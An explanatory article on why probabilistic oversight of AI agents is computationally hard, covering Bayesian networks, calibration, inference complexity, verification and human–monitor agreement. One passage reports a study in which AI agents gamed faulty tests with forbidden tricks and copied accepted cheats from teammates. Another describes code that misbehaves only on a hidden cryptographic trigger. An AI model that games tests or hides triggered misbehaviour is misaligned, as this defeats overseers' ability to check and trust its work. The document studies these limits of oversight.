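# Tractability of Probabilistic Oversight and Monitoring of AI Behaviour

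## What does an overseer have to compute?

Probabilistic oversight of an AI system means estimating how likely the system is to cause harm and using the estimate to make decisions, such as whether to allow an action, have a person check it first, or release the model. The overseer is the person, group, program or mixture of these that assigns the probabilities. A monitor is an automated overseer, typically a second AI model that scores the first one's actions or outputs. Writing down a single probability is easy, but computing the overall risk becomes difficult when there are many outcomes that affect one another, because the risk depends on how likely they are to occur together as well as how likely each is alone.

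Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by running commands and reading the results, reaches 40 checkpoints in one run. At each checkpoint, the overseer marks a pass or a fail depending on whether anything has gone wrong since the last one, such as the agent deleting a file it should have kept. Based on past experience, each checkpoint has a 1% chance of failure. How worried should the overseer be about the run as a whole?

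### Joint, marginal and conditional probabilities

The 1% figures are marginal probabilities, meaning that each gives the chance of one outcome regardless of the others. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination, such as "checkpoints 3 and 17 fail and the rest pass". Forty pass-or-fail results have 2^40 possible combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the last can be calculated from the rest, and specifying the joint distribution takes 2^40 − 1 numbers, or 1,099,511,627,775. *Structure Learning and Parameter Estimation for Graphical Models* (2023) gives the general formula, 2^n − 1 numbers for n yes-or-no variables, and treats a table listing every combination as unmanageable for all but small n.

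A conditional probability is the chance of one outcome given that another has happened. One can write any joint distribution as a chain of these: the probability of the result at checkpoint 1, times the probability of the result at checkpoint 2 given the result at checkpoint 1, and so on. The chain does not by itself reduce the number of probabilities required. Checkpoint 1 requires one, checkpoint 2 requires two (one for each possible result at checkpoint 1), checkpoint 3 requires four, and checkpoint 40 requires 2^39, one for every possible sequence of earlier results. The total, 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^39, is again 2^40 − 1.

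An overseer needs fewer numbers if it can ignore parts of the history that don't affect the next outcome. If the results are independent, no history matters and 40 numbers are enough. A milder assumption is sparse dependence, where each outcome depends directly on only a few others. With at most three direct influences, a checkpoint's table has at most 2^3 = 8 entries, so 40 tables have at most 320. (The exact maximum is 303, because the first three checkpoints have fewer than three predecessors.) Models of this kind are called Bayesian networks, and are usually drawn as a graph with an arrow from each influence to the outcome it affects. *On the Number of Samples Needed to Learn the Correct Structure* (2012) uses the same counting rule for them. Writing a joint distribution as a product of small pieces, each involving a few outcomes, is called factorisation.

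Conditional independence allows an overseer to ignore history. Two outcomes x and y are conditionally independent given a third, z, if learning one of them reveals nothing more about the other once z is known. *Required sample size for learning sparse Bayesian networks with many variables* writes this as P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z).

The forecasting essay *What is calibration?* gives an example in which an economic downturn has a 4% chance of happening. A company fails with probability 70% in a downturn and 2.3% otherwise, so by the law of total probability its overall chance of failing is 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.023, or about 5%. If a second company has the same figures, and the downturn is the only link between them, both fail with probability 0.04 × 0.70² + 0.96 × 0.023², or about 2%. Multiplying the two companies' overall chances of failing gives 0.25%, which is eight times too low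 even though each of those chances is correct.

### What the single probabilities settle

Suppose the overseer knows the 40 marginals but nothing about dependence. For any two events, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The subtracted term is never negative, so P(A or B) is at most P(A) + P(B). Adding the other events one at a time extends this bound to all 40, so the chance of at least one failure is at most 40 × 1% = 40%. The chance is also at least 1%, because every run in which checkpoint 1 fails has at least one failure.

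These bounds, which go back to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet, are the best available without further information, because each is exact for some pattern of dependence. If a single hidden fault makes all the checkpoints fail together, the chance of any failure is 1%. If two failures never occur in the same run, it is 40%. If the checkpoints are independent, all 40 pass with probability 0.99^40 = 0.669, so the chance of at least one failure is about 33%.

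| Pattern of failures | At least one fails | All 40 fail | Failures in 1,000 runs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together or none | 1% | 1% | 400, in 10 runs |
| Independent | 33% | 10^−80 | 400, in about 331 runs |
| Never two in one run | 40% | 0 | 400, in 400 runs |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, because averages add whether or not failures are independent. The error from wrongly assuming independence therefore depends on the question. The assumption can understate the probability that at least one failure occurs by at most seven percentage points, and it overstates that probability if failures cluster. But it puts the probability that everything fails at effectively zero when the true value may be 1%.

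### Why an overseer needs the joint distribution

Developers often stack several safeguards so that harm gets through only if all of them fail, which makes the probability of joint failure the quantity to compute. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is 10^−10 if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the ten add nothing. Testing each safeguard separately cannot distinguish these cases, because each one fails 10% of the time in both.

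Harm that needs a sequence of steps has the same structure. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) compute risk as the product of how often someone starts the sequence, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, and the size of the resulting harm. The second term is a joint probability, so to calculate it by multiplication, the overseer needs the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. This can be well above the step's average probability, since an attacker good enough to get through the first step is probably better than average at the next. Murray and colleagues also note that in the related practice of putting numbers on safety arguments, simple methods of combining the numbers often rest on doubtful assumptions of independence.

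*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how far conditional and marginal probabilities can differ in AI behaviour. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Shared circumstances could explain some of that gap, but Vaid also varied the record of teammates' work directly, and a single accepted cheat in it raised cheating by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, shown an accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An overseer therefore cannot assume that the failure rate or the dependence between failures measured for one model will hold for another.

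### Calibration and coherence

Calibration is one standard for judging an overseer who states probabilities. An overseer is calibrated if, among the cases they give probability p, a fraction p turn out true. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) formally defines a forecast f(x) of an outcome y, equal to 1 or 0, as calibrated if the average of f(x) − y over the cases where f(x) = v is zero for every value v. The paper explains that the definition uses groups of cases because the probability of a one-off event generally can't be verified.

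Calibration is a weak requirement. An overseer who answers "1%" for every checkpoint of every run is calibrated if 1% of checkpoints fail, but gives no help in choosing which run to stop. Foster and Hart (2022) illustrate this in *Calibeating* with weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score (the average squared distance between forecast and outcome) of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. The Brier score equals the calibration error plus a refinement term, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days that received the same forecast. The second forecaster's entire score comes from the refinement term. Foster and Hart also recall an older theorem that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does,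 and so without knowing anything about weather.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) describes calibrated forecasts as predicting how many events will occur but not which ones. If the forecasts for the single outcomes at the 40 checkpoints are calibrated, we should expect about 400 failures in 1,000 runs. Those failures could fall in 10 runs or in 400, depending on the joint distribution, which calibrated marginals don't determine.

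Coherence is the requirement that answers to related questions jointly obey the laws of probability. Checking it does not require knowing the outcomes. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Someone who trades on those numbers would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is false. They would lose 30 cents either way, because they spend $1.30 and exactly one ticket pays out.

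Neither calibration nor coherence implies the other. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an overseer takes the chance of rain from Foster and Hart's perfect forecaster and the chance of a dry day from the one who always says 50%. Each set of answers is calibrated, but on rainy days the two probabilities add up to 150%. An overseer that says "90% rain, 10% dry" every day is coherent but badly calibrated.

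Some current models give nearly coherent probabilities, and others do not. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, statements and their negations, and measured the probability it assigned to "yes" as its next word. The model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether models follow the law of total probability. It asked each model, in separate calls, for the chance of an event, the chance of each possible hidden circumstance, and the chance of the event in each circumstance. The average gap between the direct answer and the total calculated from the other answers was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, bigger gaps went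 with bigger errors against the truth, so the check is useful when nobody knows the right answer. A small gap is less informative, because an overseer who ignores the evidence and gives the event a 50% chance, both overall and in every circumstance, passes perfectly as long as the chances given to the circumstances add up to 1.

### Four difficulties

The difficulty in stating the distribution is its size. The full table for 40 checkpoints has over a trillion entries, but a few hundred are enough if the dependence between checkpoints is sparse.

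A compact model can still be hard to compute with. The chance that every checkpoint passes is a product of 40 table entries, taken from the model's 303 numbers. But the chance that checkpoint 40 fails is a sum over every combination of outcomes at the other 39 checkpoints, which has 2^39 terms if computed naively. Reordering the sum often makes it far shorter. How much shorter depends on the shape of the graph, as summarised by its treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from a tree.

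An overseer also has to fill in the entries, and one who learns them from logs will soon find rows with no data. If three direct influences each fail independently in 1% of runs, all three fail together about once in a million runs, so a log of ten thousand runs will almost certainly contain no example.

Where records are missing, the overseer can ask people or models for estimates, but this is slow and introduces errors, including incoherence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks to model the baseline risk of cyberattacks carried out without AI help. The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates in structured rounds, for only one attack scenario. It also reports experiments with using language models to produce estimates at scale.

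### What "tractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, such as n or n³, rather than exponentially, such as 2^n. The full table for 40 checkpoints has 2^40 entries, which a computer processing a billion entries a second gets through in about 18 minutes. Going from 40 to 80 checkpoints doubles the size of the sparse description, but it raises the time needed for the full table to about 38 million years.

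This standard usually refers to the worst case, so a method counts as fast only if it is fast on every input of a given size. As *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) recounts, the computer scientist Leonid Levin observed that many problems that are hard by this measure may be easy on most inputs that arise in practice. He proposed attaching a probability distribution to the inputs and asking whether the running time is polynomial on average over it. Even for NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, it is unknown whether worst-case hardness can be turned into average-case hardness. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues call this a central open problem in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026).

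A worst-case theorem can rule out a method that is fast for every pattern of dependence, but it doesn't show whether the patterns in one agent's behaviour are among the hard ones. An overseer can expect a method that has been fast and accurate on average to perform as well only on cases drawn from the same distribution, and an agent given new tools or new teammates may produce cases from a different one.

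## Why are probabilities over interacting outcomes hard to compute?

Even a sparse model, like the one that describes 40 checkpoints with 303 numbers, can be hard to calculate with. This is because a small network of probabilities can encode a hard logic puzzle in such a way that computing one probability also solves the puzzle.

In a Bayesian network, the outcomes that directly influence another outcome are called its parents. Each outcome has a table of its probabilities given its parents, and the probability of a full combination of outcomes is the product of one entry from each table: P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ). Inference means calculating any other probability from these tables, such as the chance of one outcome alone or given that certain others have occurred.

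### A logic puzzle written as a network

The puzzle, called satisfiability or SAT, is to decide whether a formula's variables can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, the formula (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) has three bracketed clauses, and an assignment has to satisfy all of them. Two of the eight possible assignments do, one with only B true and the other with only B false. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time on every formula. SAT is also NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

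Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that inference is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP, by translating formulas into networks:

1. Each variable becomes a node with no parents and a 50% chance of being true.
2. Each clause becomes a node whose parents are the variables in it. Its table contains only 0s and 1s, so the node is true exactly when the clause is.
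3. A chain of further nodes joins the clauses. The first is true if clauses 1 and 2 are both true, the next if the first is true and clause 3 is too, and so on. The last node, Y, is true exactly when the whole formula is.

All assignments are equally likely, so P(Y) is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. In the example, that is 2/8, or 25%. P(Y) is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an overseer that could quickly tell whether a marginal probability exceeds zero could also quickly solve SAT.

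The network is also small. SAT is NP-complete even when every clause has three variables, so no node needs more than three parents, the same limit as in the checkpoint example. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network of 899 nodes with fewer than 5,000 table entries. Sparse dependence is therefore not enough to make inference tractable. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* extends Cooper's result to networks with more restricted shapes. It also proves that finding the most probable combination of outcomes is NP-hard, which matters to an overseer trying to reconstruct what went wrong in a run.

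### From deciding to counting

Multiplying P(Y) by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions, so computing P(Y) exactly is as hard as counting them. Leslie Valiant named the class of such counting problems #P ("sharp P"). Theorists believe its hardest members, the #P-complete problems, are much harder than SAT.

*On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) reduced several kinds of reasoning under uncertainty, including inference in Bayesian networks, to counting the solutions of a logical formula. It also showed that counting solutions can be hard even when deciding whether one exists is trivial. For example, setting every variable to true satisfies any formula that never uses "not", but counting all the solutions of such formulas is intractable even when the clauses are very short and each variable appears in only a few of them.

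An overseer could face this problem with ordinary risks. Suppose an agent has 100 possible faults, each independent of the rest and present in half of all runs. Harm occurs when both faults from any pair on a known list are present. The chance of a safe run is the number of fault combinations that avoid every listed pair, divided by 2¹⁰⁰. For an arbitrary list of pairs, counting these combinations is #P-complete, even though the faults are independent and their probabilities are known.

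### What approximation changes

Overseers rarely need exact probabilities, but whether approximating them is easier depends on the kind of error overseers can accept. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, gives the standard definitions of absolute and relative error. An estimate V of a probability p has absolute error ε if p − ε ≤ V ≤ p + ε, and relative error ε if p/(1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ p(1 + ε). If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only one in a million in absolute terms, but it doesn't meet the relative error bound, however large ε is.

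Marginal probabilities are easy to estimate to a fixed absolute error. The overseer simulates the network from parents to children, drawing each outcome at random from the appropriate row of its table, and repeats this K times. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed frequency differs from the true probability by more than α is at most 2e^(−2α²K), so about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate a marginal probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size.

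A fixed relative error is a much stronger requirement. A relative approximation is zero exactly when the true value is zero, so any relative approximation of P(Y) reveals whether the formula has a solution. If a formula with 100 variables has one solution, P(Y) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and sampling will almost certainly return zero. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that it is NP-hard even to determine in advance whether the number of samples needed for a given relative error is finite, because it is finite only if the probability isn't zero.

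Once the overseer conditions on evidence, even a fixed absolute error is hard to achieve. As Huggins recounts, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating P(Y | Z = z) to within a given absolute or relative error is NP-hard. Randomised methods can't do it efficiently either, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most theorists doubt.

Approximating a conditional probability can be as hard as solving SAT. Suppose we add a fair coin W to the SAT network and let the evidence E be true if either the coin lands heads and the variables satisfy the formula, or the coin lands tails and every variable is false. If the formula has s solutions, then P(heads | E) = s/(s + 1). This is 0 if there are no solutions and at least 1/2 if there are any, so an estimate within 0.2 of the truth is enough to tell whether the formula has a solution. Sampling fails because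 the evidence is rare, so almost no simulated run matches it, even though P(heads | E) need not be small.

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that inference is hard even with a single piece of evidence if the network may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They also found a fast randomised method for networks without such extreme probabilities.

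### The questions an overseer asks

Plain sampling works for easier questions, such as how often checkpoint 12 fails across all runs. But an overseer watching an agent usually wants a conditional probability, the chance of harm given what the agent has done so far. If the record contains 20 yes-or-no observations, each a fair coin flip under the model, about one simulated run in a million will match all of them, and each further observation halves that share. The harms that matter most also tend to have small probabilities, and an estimate accurate only to within one percentage point can't show that a risk is below a developer's release limit of one in 100,000.

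*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) shows that deciding whether a risk exceeds a limit is, in general, as hard as counting solutions exactly. Someone who can compare the number of solutions with any limit can find the number itself by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. The difficulty comes from cases very close to the limit.

They therefore propose two limits with a gap between them. The method must return "high" if the probability is above the upper limit and "low" if it is below the lower one, but may return either in between. If the lower limit is less than a quarter of the upper one, a randomised method needs only a few calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The method adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the solutions on average, and then checks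 whether any remain. An overseer could use this to separate designs with a risk above one in a billion from those below one in ten billion, where plain sampling would take billions of runs. Each call to the solver can still take exponential time in the worst case, although related counting methods have worked on formulas with almost a million variables.

Some overseers will have only estimates for pairs of outcomes, not a complete set of tables. With 40 checkpoints, there are 780 pairs. *On the Complexity of Statistical Reasoning* shows that even with a probability for every pair, it is NP-hard to distinguish a consistent set of estimates from one in which at least one estimate must be wrong by some fixed amount.

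### Counting the unsafe inputs of a neural network

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which don't come with probability tables, but an overseer who starts from the network itself meets the same obstacle. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari and colleagues (2023) consider a trained network, a condition on its inputs and a property its outputs should have. The problem is to count the permitted inputs for which the output lacks the property. Dividing that count by the number of permitted inputs gives the probability of a violation when all permitted inputs are equally likely.

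Earlier work showed how to turn a SAT formula into a neural network that violates its required property on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. Marzari and colleagues observe that this translation preserves the number of solutions, so counting unsafe inputs is #P-complete. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites this result as a reason to use approximate counts with probabilistic error bounds.

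*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta et al., 2019) presents NPAQ, a tool for estimating how many inputs are unsafe for a binarized network, whose activations and often weights take only two values. NPAQ converts the network into a logical formula with as many solutions as there are unsafe inputs, then estimates that number with a guaranteed error and confidence. Running a network on random inputs already gives the unsafe fraction to a fixed absolute error, so such tools are most useful when unsafe inputs are rare and that error could be larger than the fraction itself.

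The difficulty remains when networks use simpler arithmetic. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) studies networks that store their numbers at low precision. For these networks, even deciding whether an unsafe input exists is PSPACE-hard if the output property may be any formula in a standard logic of fixed-width binary numbers. (PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains NP.) Goyal and Dutta (2026) analyse three further verification problems in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*.

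All of this work assumes that someone can define "unsafe" as a precise property of the output. That is possible for a robot's speed limit but much harder for a language model's medical advice. A count that weights all permitted inputs equally may also be far from the risk in real use, where some inputs are much more common than others.

### The cost of reaching agreement

If a person oversees an AI with the help of a monitor, each may have information the other lacks, and they have to exchange enough of it to settle on an estimate. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians with a common prior (the same probabilities before either sees any evidence) must have equal estimates if those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge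 and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, bound how far apart the estimates can be when common knowledge is only approximate.

Aumann's theorem leaves open how long the conversation takes. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) analysed two agents who take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. With a common prior, their estimates come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each agent knows. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 messages. The proof tracks the average square of the estimates, which cannot exceed 1. While the agents still disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, every message raises this average by more than δε².

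Aaronson had expected the opposite, and concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. But every message contains a Bayesian estimate that an agent has to compute. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion when ε = δ = 0.1. The procedure also assumes that agents can sample states of the world consistent with what they initially know. In a general Bayesian network, such sampling requires conditioning on evidence, which is the hard problem already described.

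Agreement doesn't imply accuracy either, since two agents with the same bad prior can agree on a wrong answer. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it is an open question when agents can agree efficiently and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) makes progress on both by replacing Bayesian rationality with a form of calibration. Each party's estimates must be right on average across cases where its current estimate is the same and the other party's last estimate is the same. In all but a fraction δ of cases, the two parties' estimates come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, and their final estimates have a lower squared error than either party's first ones. The guarantee requires a long series of cases, with the outcome revealed after each. An overseer can get such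 a series for failed software tests, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption that agents share a prior and considers N agents who must agree on M objectives, each defined over D possible states of the world. In the table, ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are, and the rows from Nayebi omit constant factors.

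| Result | Communication | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, enough for agreement | 1/(δε²) messages | Two agents, one quantity, common prior |
| Nayebi, needed by any method | MN² log(1/ε) bits | Worst-case objectives and priors |
| Nayebi, needed by a restricted class of methods | MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)] bits | Agents first construct a common prior; each bit changes likelihoods by a limited factor |
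| Nayebi, enough for agreement | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | Unlimited computing power, honest messages; agents know what information each could have |

When the priors differ, the number of messages needed also depends on D, the number of possible combinations of outcomes. For 40 pass-or-fail checkpoints, D is 2⁴⁰, so a person and a monitor with different priors may need on the order of a trillion messages, whereas 1,000 would be enough with a common prior.

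Nayebi also concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The bound that applies to every method supports this only if the number of objectives is enormous. With ten objectives, five agents and ε = 0.01, MN² log₂(1/ε) is about 1,700 bits, less than a page of text. The proof also gives each objective separate inputs, so settling one doesn't help settle the next. Real objectives often overlap, so settling them together could take fewer bits.

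For agents with limited computing power, the time in Nayebi's guarantee grows exponentially with D. Requiring the agents to be hard to distinguish from perfect Bayesians raises that time to about 10^(10^13) steps, even for two agents with a common prior and the very loose targets ε = δ = 1/2. This upper bound for one procedure makes the guarantee useless in practice, but it doesn't show that every procedure is that slow.

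Nayebi proves an exponential lower bound for a family of sampling-based methods. The proof uses priors that differ by only about e^(−D), so the agents need about e^D samples to detect the difference. The practical advice is to concentrate oversight on the states where errors would be most dangerous instead of covering all states evenly. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), adds that agreement can take much less computation when the agents' updated beliefs factorise into a graph of small treewidth.

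### How far worst-case theorems reach

The computational results depend on an unproved conjecture. As Suermondt and Cooper note in *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*, nobody has proved that NP-hard problems need exponential time. If P equalled NP, fast randomised methods would exist for relative approximation and for thresholds with a gap. The lower bounds on communication would still hold, because they count the bits that agents must exchange and assume nothing about computing speed.

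A more practical objection is that these theorems concern only worst cases. The hard networks in the proofs are logic puzzles whose tables contain only 0s and 1s, whereas an agent's failures may be noisier and less interconnected. Chakraborty and colleagues report that several methods with bad worst cases have performed well in practice, and suggest that either the users didn't need the guarantees or their problems belonged to an easier class. An overseer who has to vouch that a risk is small does need guarantees, so they can rely only on the second explanation and need evidence that the system's behaviour belongs to the easier class.

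There is some reason to doubt that it always will. Software agents work with permission checks, tests and if-then rules, so tables full of 0s and 1s naturally describe much of what they do. People can also build hard cases on purpose, such as a program that misbehaves only when a cryptographic function turns the input into a particular stored value. If the cryptography is sound, even an overseer who reads every line can't feasibly find an input that triggers the misbehaviour.

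Hardness is also a claim about how computing time grows with the size of the model, so it doesn't rule out exact calculation on models as small as the one for 40 checkpoints. A monitor far more capable than any person may have better heuristics and faster hardware, but if the conjectures hold, it too has no fast method that works on every network. Any overseer can guarantee an accurate estimate of a small or conditional probability in a large model only by using some special feature of the system, such as a nearly tree-shaped graph or the absence of near-certain links, and showing that the system has it.

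## Which dependence structures make the computation feasible?

An overseer can do exact calculations with hundreds of interacting outcomes if their dependence graph is close enough to a tree. Other structures can also make the calculation feasible, such as identical copies of one system or influences that fade with distance. The overseer has to check whether the AI system has the structure that the calculation assumes.

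### Eliminating outcomes one at a time

Suppose an agent goes through four checkpoints in a chain, where each result depends only on the one before. The first checkpoint fails with probability 1%. Each later one fails with probability 1% after a pass and 50% after a failure. To find the chance that checkpoint 4 fails, the overseer could list the eight combinations of results at the first three checkpoints, multiply the probabilities for each combination followed by a failure at checkpoint 4, and add up the products.

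Variable elimination gets the same answer by summing out one outcome at a time:

1. Checkpoint 2 fails with probability 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0149. The overseer can now forget checkpoint 1, which affects later results only through checkpoint 2.
2. Checkpoint 3 fails with probability 0.9851 × 0.01 + 0.0149 × 0.5 = 0.0173.
3. Checkpoint 4 fails with probability 0.9827 × 0.01 + 0.0173 × 0.5 = 0.0185.

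The method moves each sum as far right as possible, which gives P(x₄) = Σ P(x₄ | x₃) Σ P(x₃ | x₂) Σ P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₁), where the sums run over x₃, x₂ and x₁ in that order. With 40 checkpoints, 39 short steps replace a sum of 2³⁹ terms.

Conditioning on evidence adds little computation. Suppose checkpoint 4 has failed, and the overseer wants to know whether checkpoint 1 failed too. If checkpoint 1 fails, the next three checkpoints fail with probabilities 0.5, 0.255 and 0.135. The probability that checkpoints 1 and 4 both fail is therefore 0.01 × 0.135 = 0.00135. Dividing this by 0.0185, the overall probability that checkpoint 4 fails, gives a 7.3% probability that checkpoint 1 failed too.

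### Treewidth

In a chain, each step needs a table over only two outcomes. In other graphs, eliminating an outcome puts all the outcomes linked to it into one table, so the tables can grow. Treewidth measures how large they become under the best elimination order.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, define it for a Bayesian network in two stages. The first is to link every two parents of the same outcome and drop the directions of the arrows, which gives the "moralised" graph. The second is to sort the outcomes into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree, following two rules:

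- Every outcome belongs to some group, and every two linked outcomes share a group.
- If two groups contain the same outcome, so does every group on the path between them.

The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth w is the smallest width of any arrangement. A chain has groups {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and so on, so its treewidth is 1.

For n yes-or-no outcomes whose dependence graph has treewidth w, variable elimination takes about n × 2^(w+1) steps, because it works through about n tables with at most 2^(w+1) entries each. If each of 40 checkpoints depends on the previous three, the treewidth is 3 and the computation takes about 640 steps. Doubling the number of checkpoints or adding 1 to the treewidth would double the number of steps.

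The treewidth also depends on how the overseer writes the model. Suppose a hidden fault affects every checkpoint in a chain of 40. Including the fault as an outcome adds it to every group and raises the treewidth from 1 to 2. If the model leaves the fault out, any two checkpoint results may remain dependent even when the other 38 are known, so an accurate graph has to link every pair, which gives a treewidth of 39.

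The definition of harm also affects the treewidth. Using a single "something went wrong" variable with all 40 checkpoints as parents raises the treewidth to 40, because moralising links all the parents to one another. Having each checkpoint update a running record of whether something has gone wrong so far gives the same information at the end, with a treewidth of only 2.

### Sparse graphs with large treewidth

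Sparse dependence doesn't guarantee small treewidth. Suppose 20 agents work side by side, and each goes through 20 checkpoints. Each result depends on the same agent's previous result and on the result of the agent to the left at the same checkpoint. The results form a square grid in which each has at most four neighbours, two that influence it and two that it influences. The model contains only 1,521 numbers.

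The treewidth of this grid is 20, the length of its side. As elimination sweeps across the grid, it must keep a table covering 20 results, since each can still affect results that the sweep hasn't reached. That table has 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. The full calculation takes about 400 × 2²¹ steps, or about a second at a billion steps per second. For 100 agents with 100 checkpoints each, the model has fewer than 40,000 numbers, but the table has about 10³⁰ entries, too many for this method to handle.

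*Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows that randomly generated networks also lose bounded treewidth as they gain links, while they are still sparse. Kwisthout and colleagues mention that engineers limit the number of parents of each outcome as a rule of thumb. This limit is necessary for low treewidth, because an outcome with k parents makes the treewidth at least k, but the grid shows that it isn't sufficient.

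### Is small treewidth necessary?

Kwisthout and colleagues asked whether a better method could handle large treewidth. They studied constraint satisfaction problems, which require choosing values for many variables so that every listed pair of variables has a permitted combination. They translated each problem into a Bayesian network whose treewidth is larger by at most a small constant, so a method that was fast on all networks of large treewidth would also be fast on the corresponding constraint problems. Dániel Marx had already ruled out such a fast method for the constraint problems, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

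The resulting theorem is that, if ETH holds, no method that accepts every network runs in time f(G) · S^(o(w/log w)), where G is the moralised graph, S is the size of the network in bits, and f is any computable function. The exponent of S must therefore grow almost as fast as the treewidth w. The theorem does not rule out faster methods that use some other property of a network, such as a graph that can be drawn without crossing lines.

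The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that solving SAT with three variables per clause takes at least cⁿ steps for some constant c above 1, where n is the number of variables. It was false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI published a refutation with a computer-checked proof in October 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, but the running time still grows far faster than any polynomial.

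The theorem of Kwisthout and colleagues therefore rests on a false assumption, but weaker assumptions support nearly the same conclusion. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the 1990 hypothesis that, for any fixed ε > 0, no algorithm solves every SAT formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis. If it holds, Cooper's translation of formulas into networks implies that no polynomial-time method handles every network of n outcomes whose treewidth is at most (log n)^1.01, because adding enough unrelated outcomes to one of Cooper's networks brings its treewidth below that limit. Variable elimination already runs in polynomial time when the treewidth is proportional to log n, so a general polynomial-time method could handle only slightly larger treewidths.

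Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts from a different assumption, that finding k mutually linked points in a large graph is hard. Apart from a technical condition, this assumption implies that the time needed to colour a graph with three colours must grow exponentially with treewidth. Colouring is a constraint problem of the kind that Kwisthout and colleagues translated, so the result suggests the same limit for inference.

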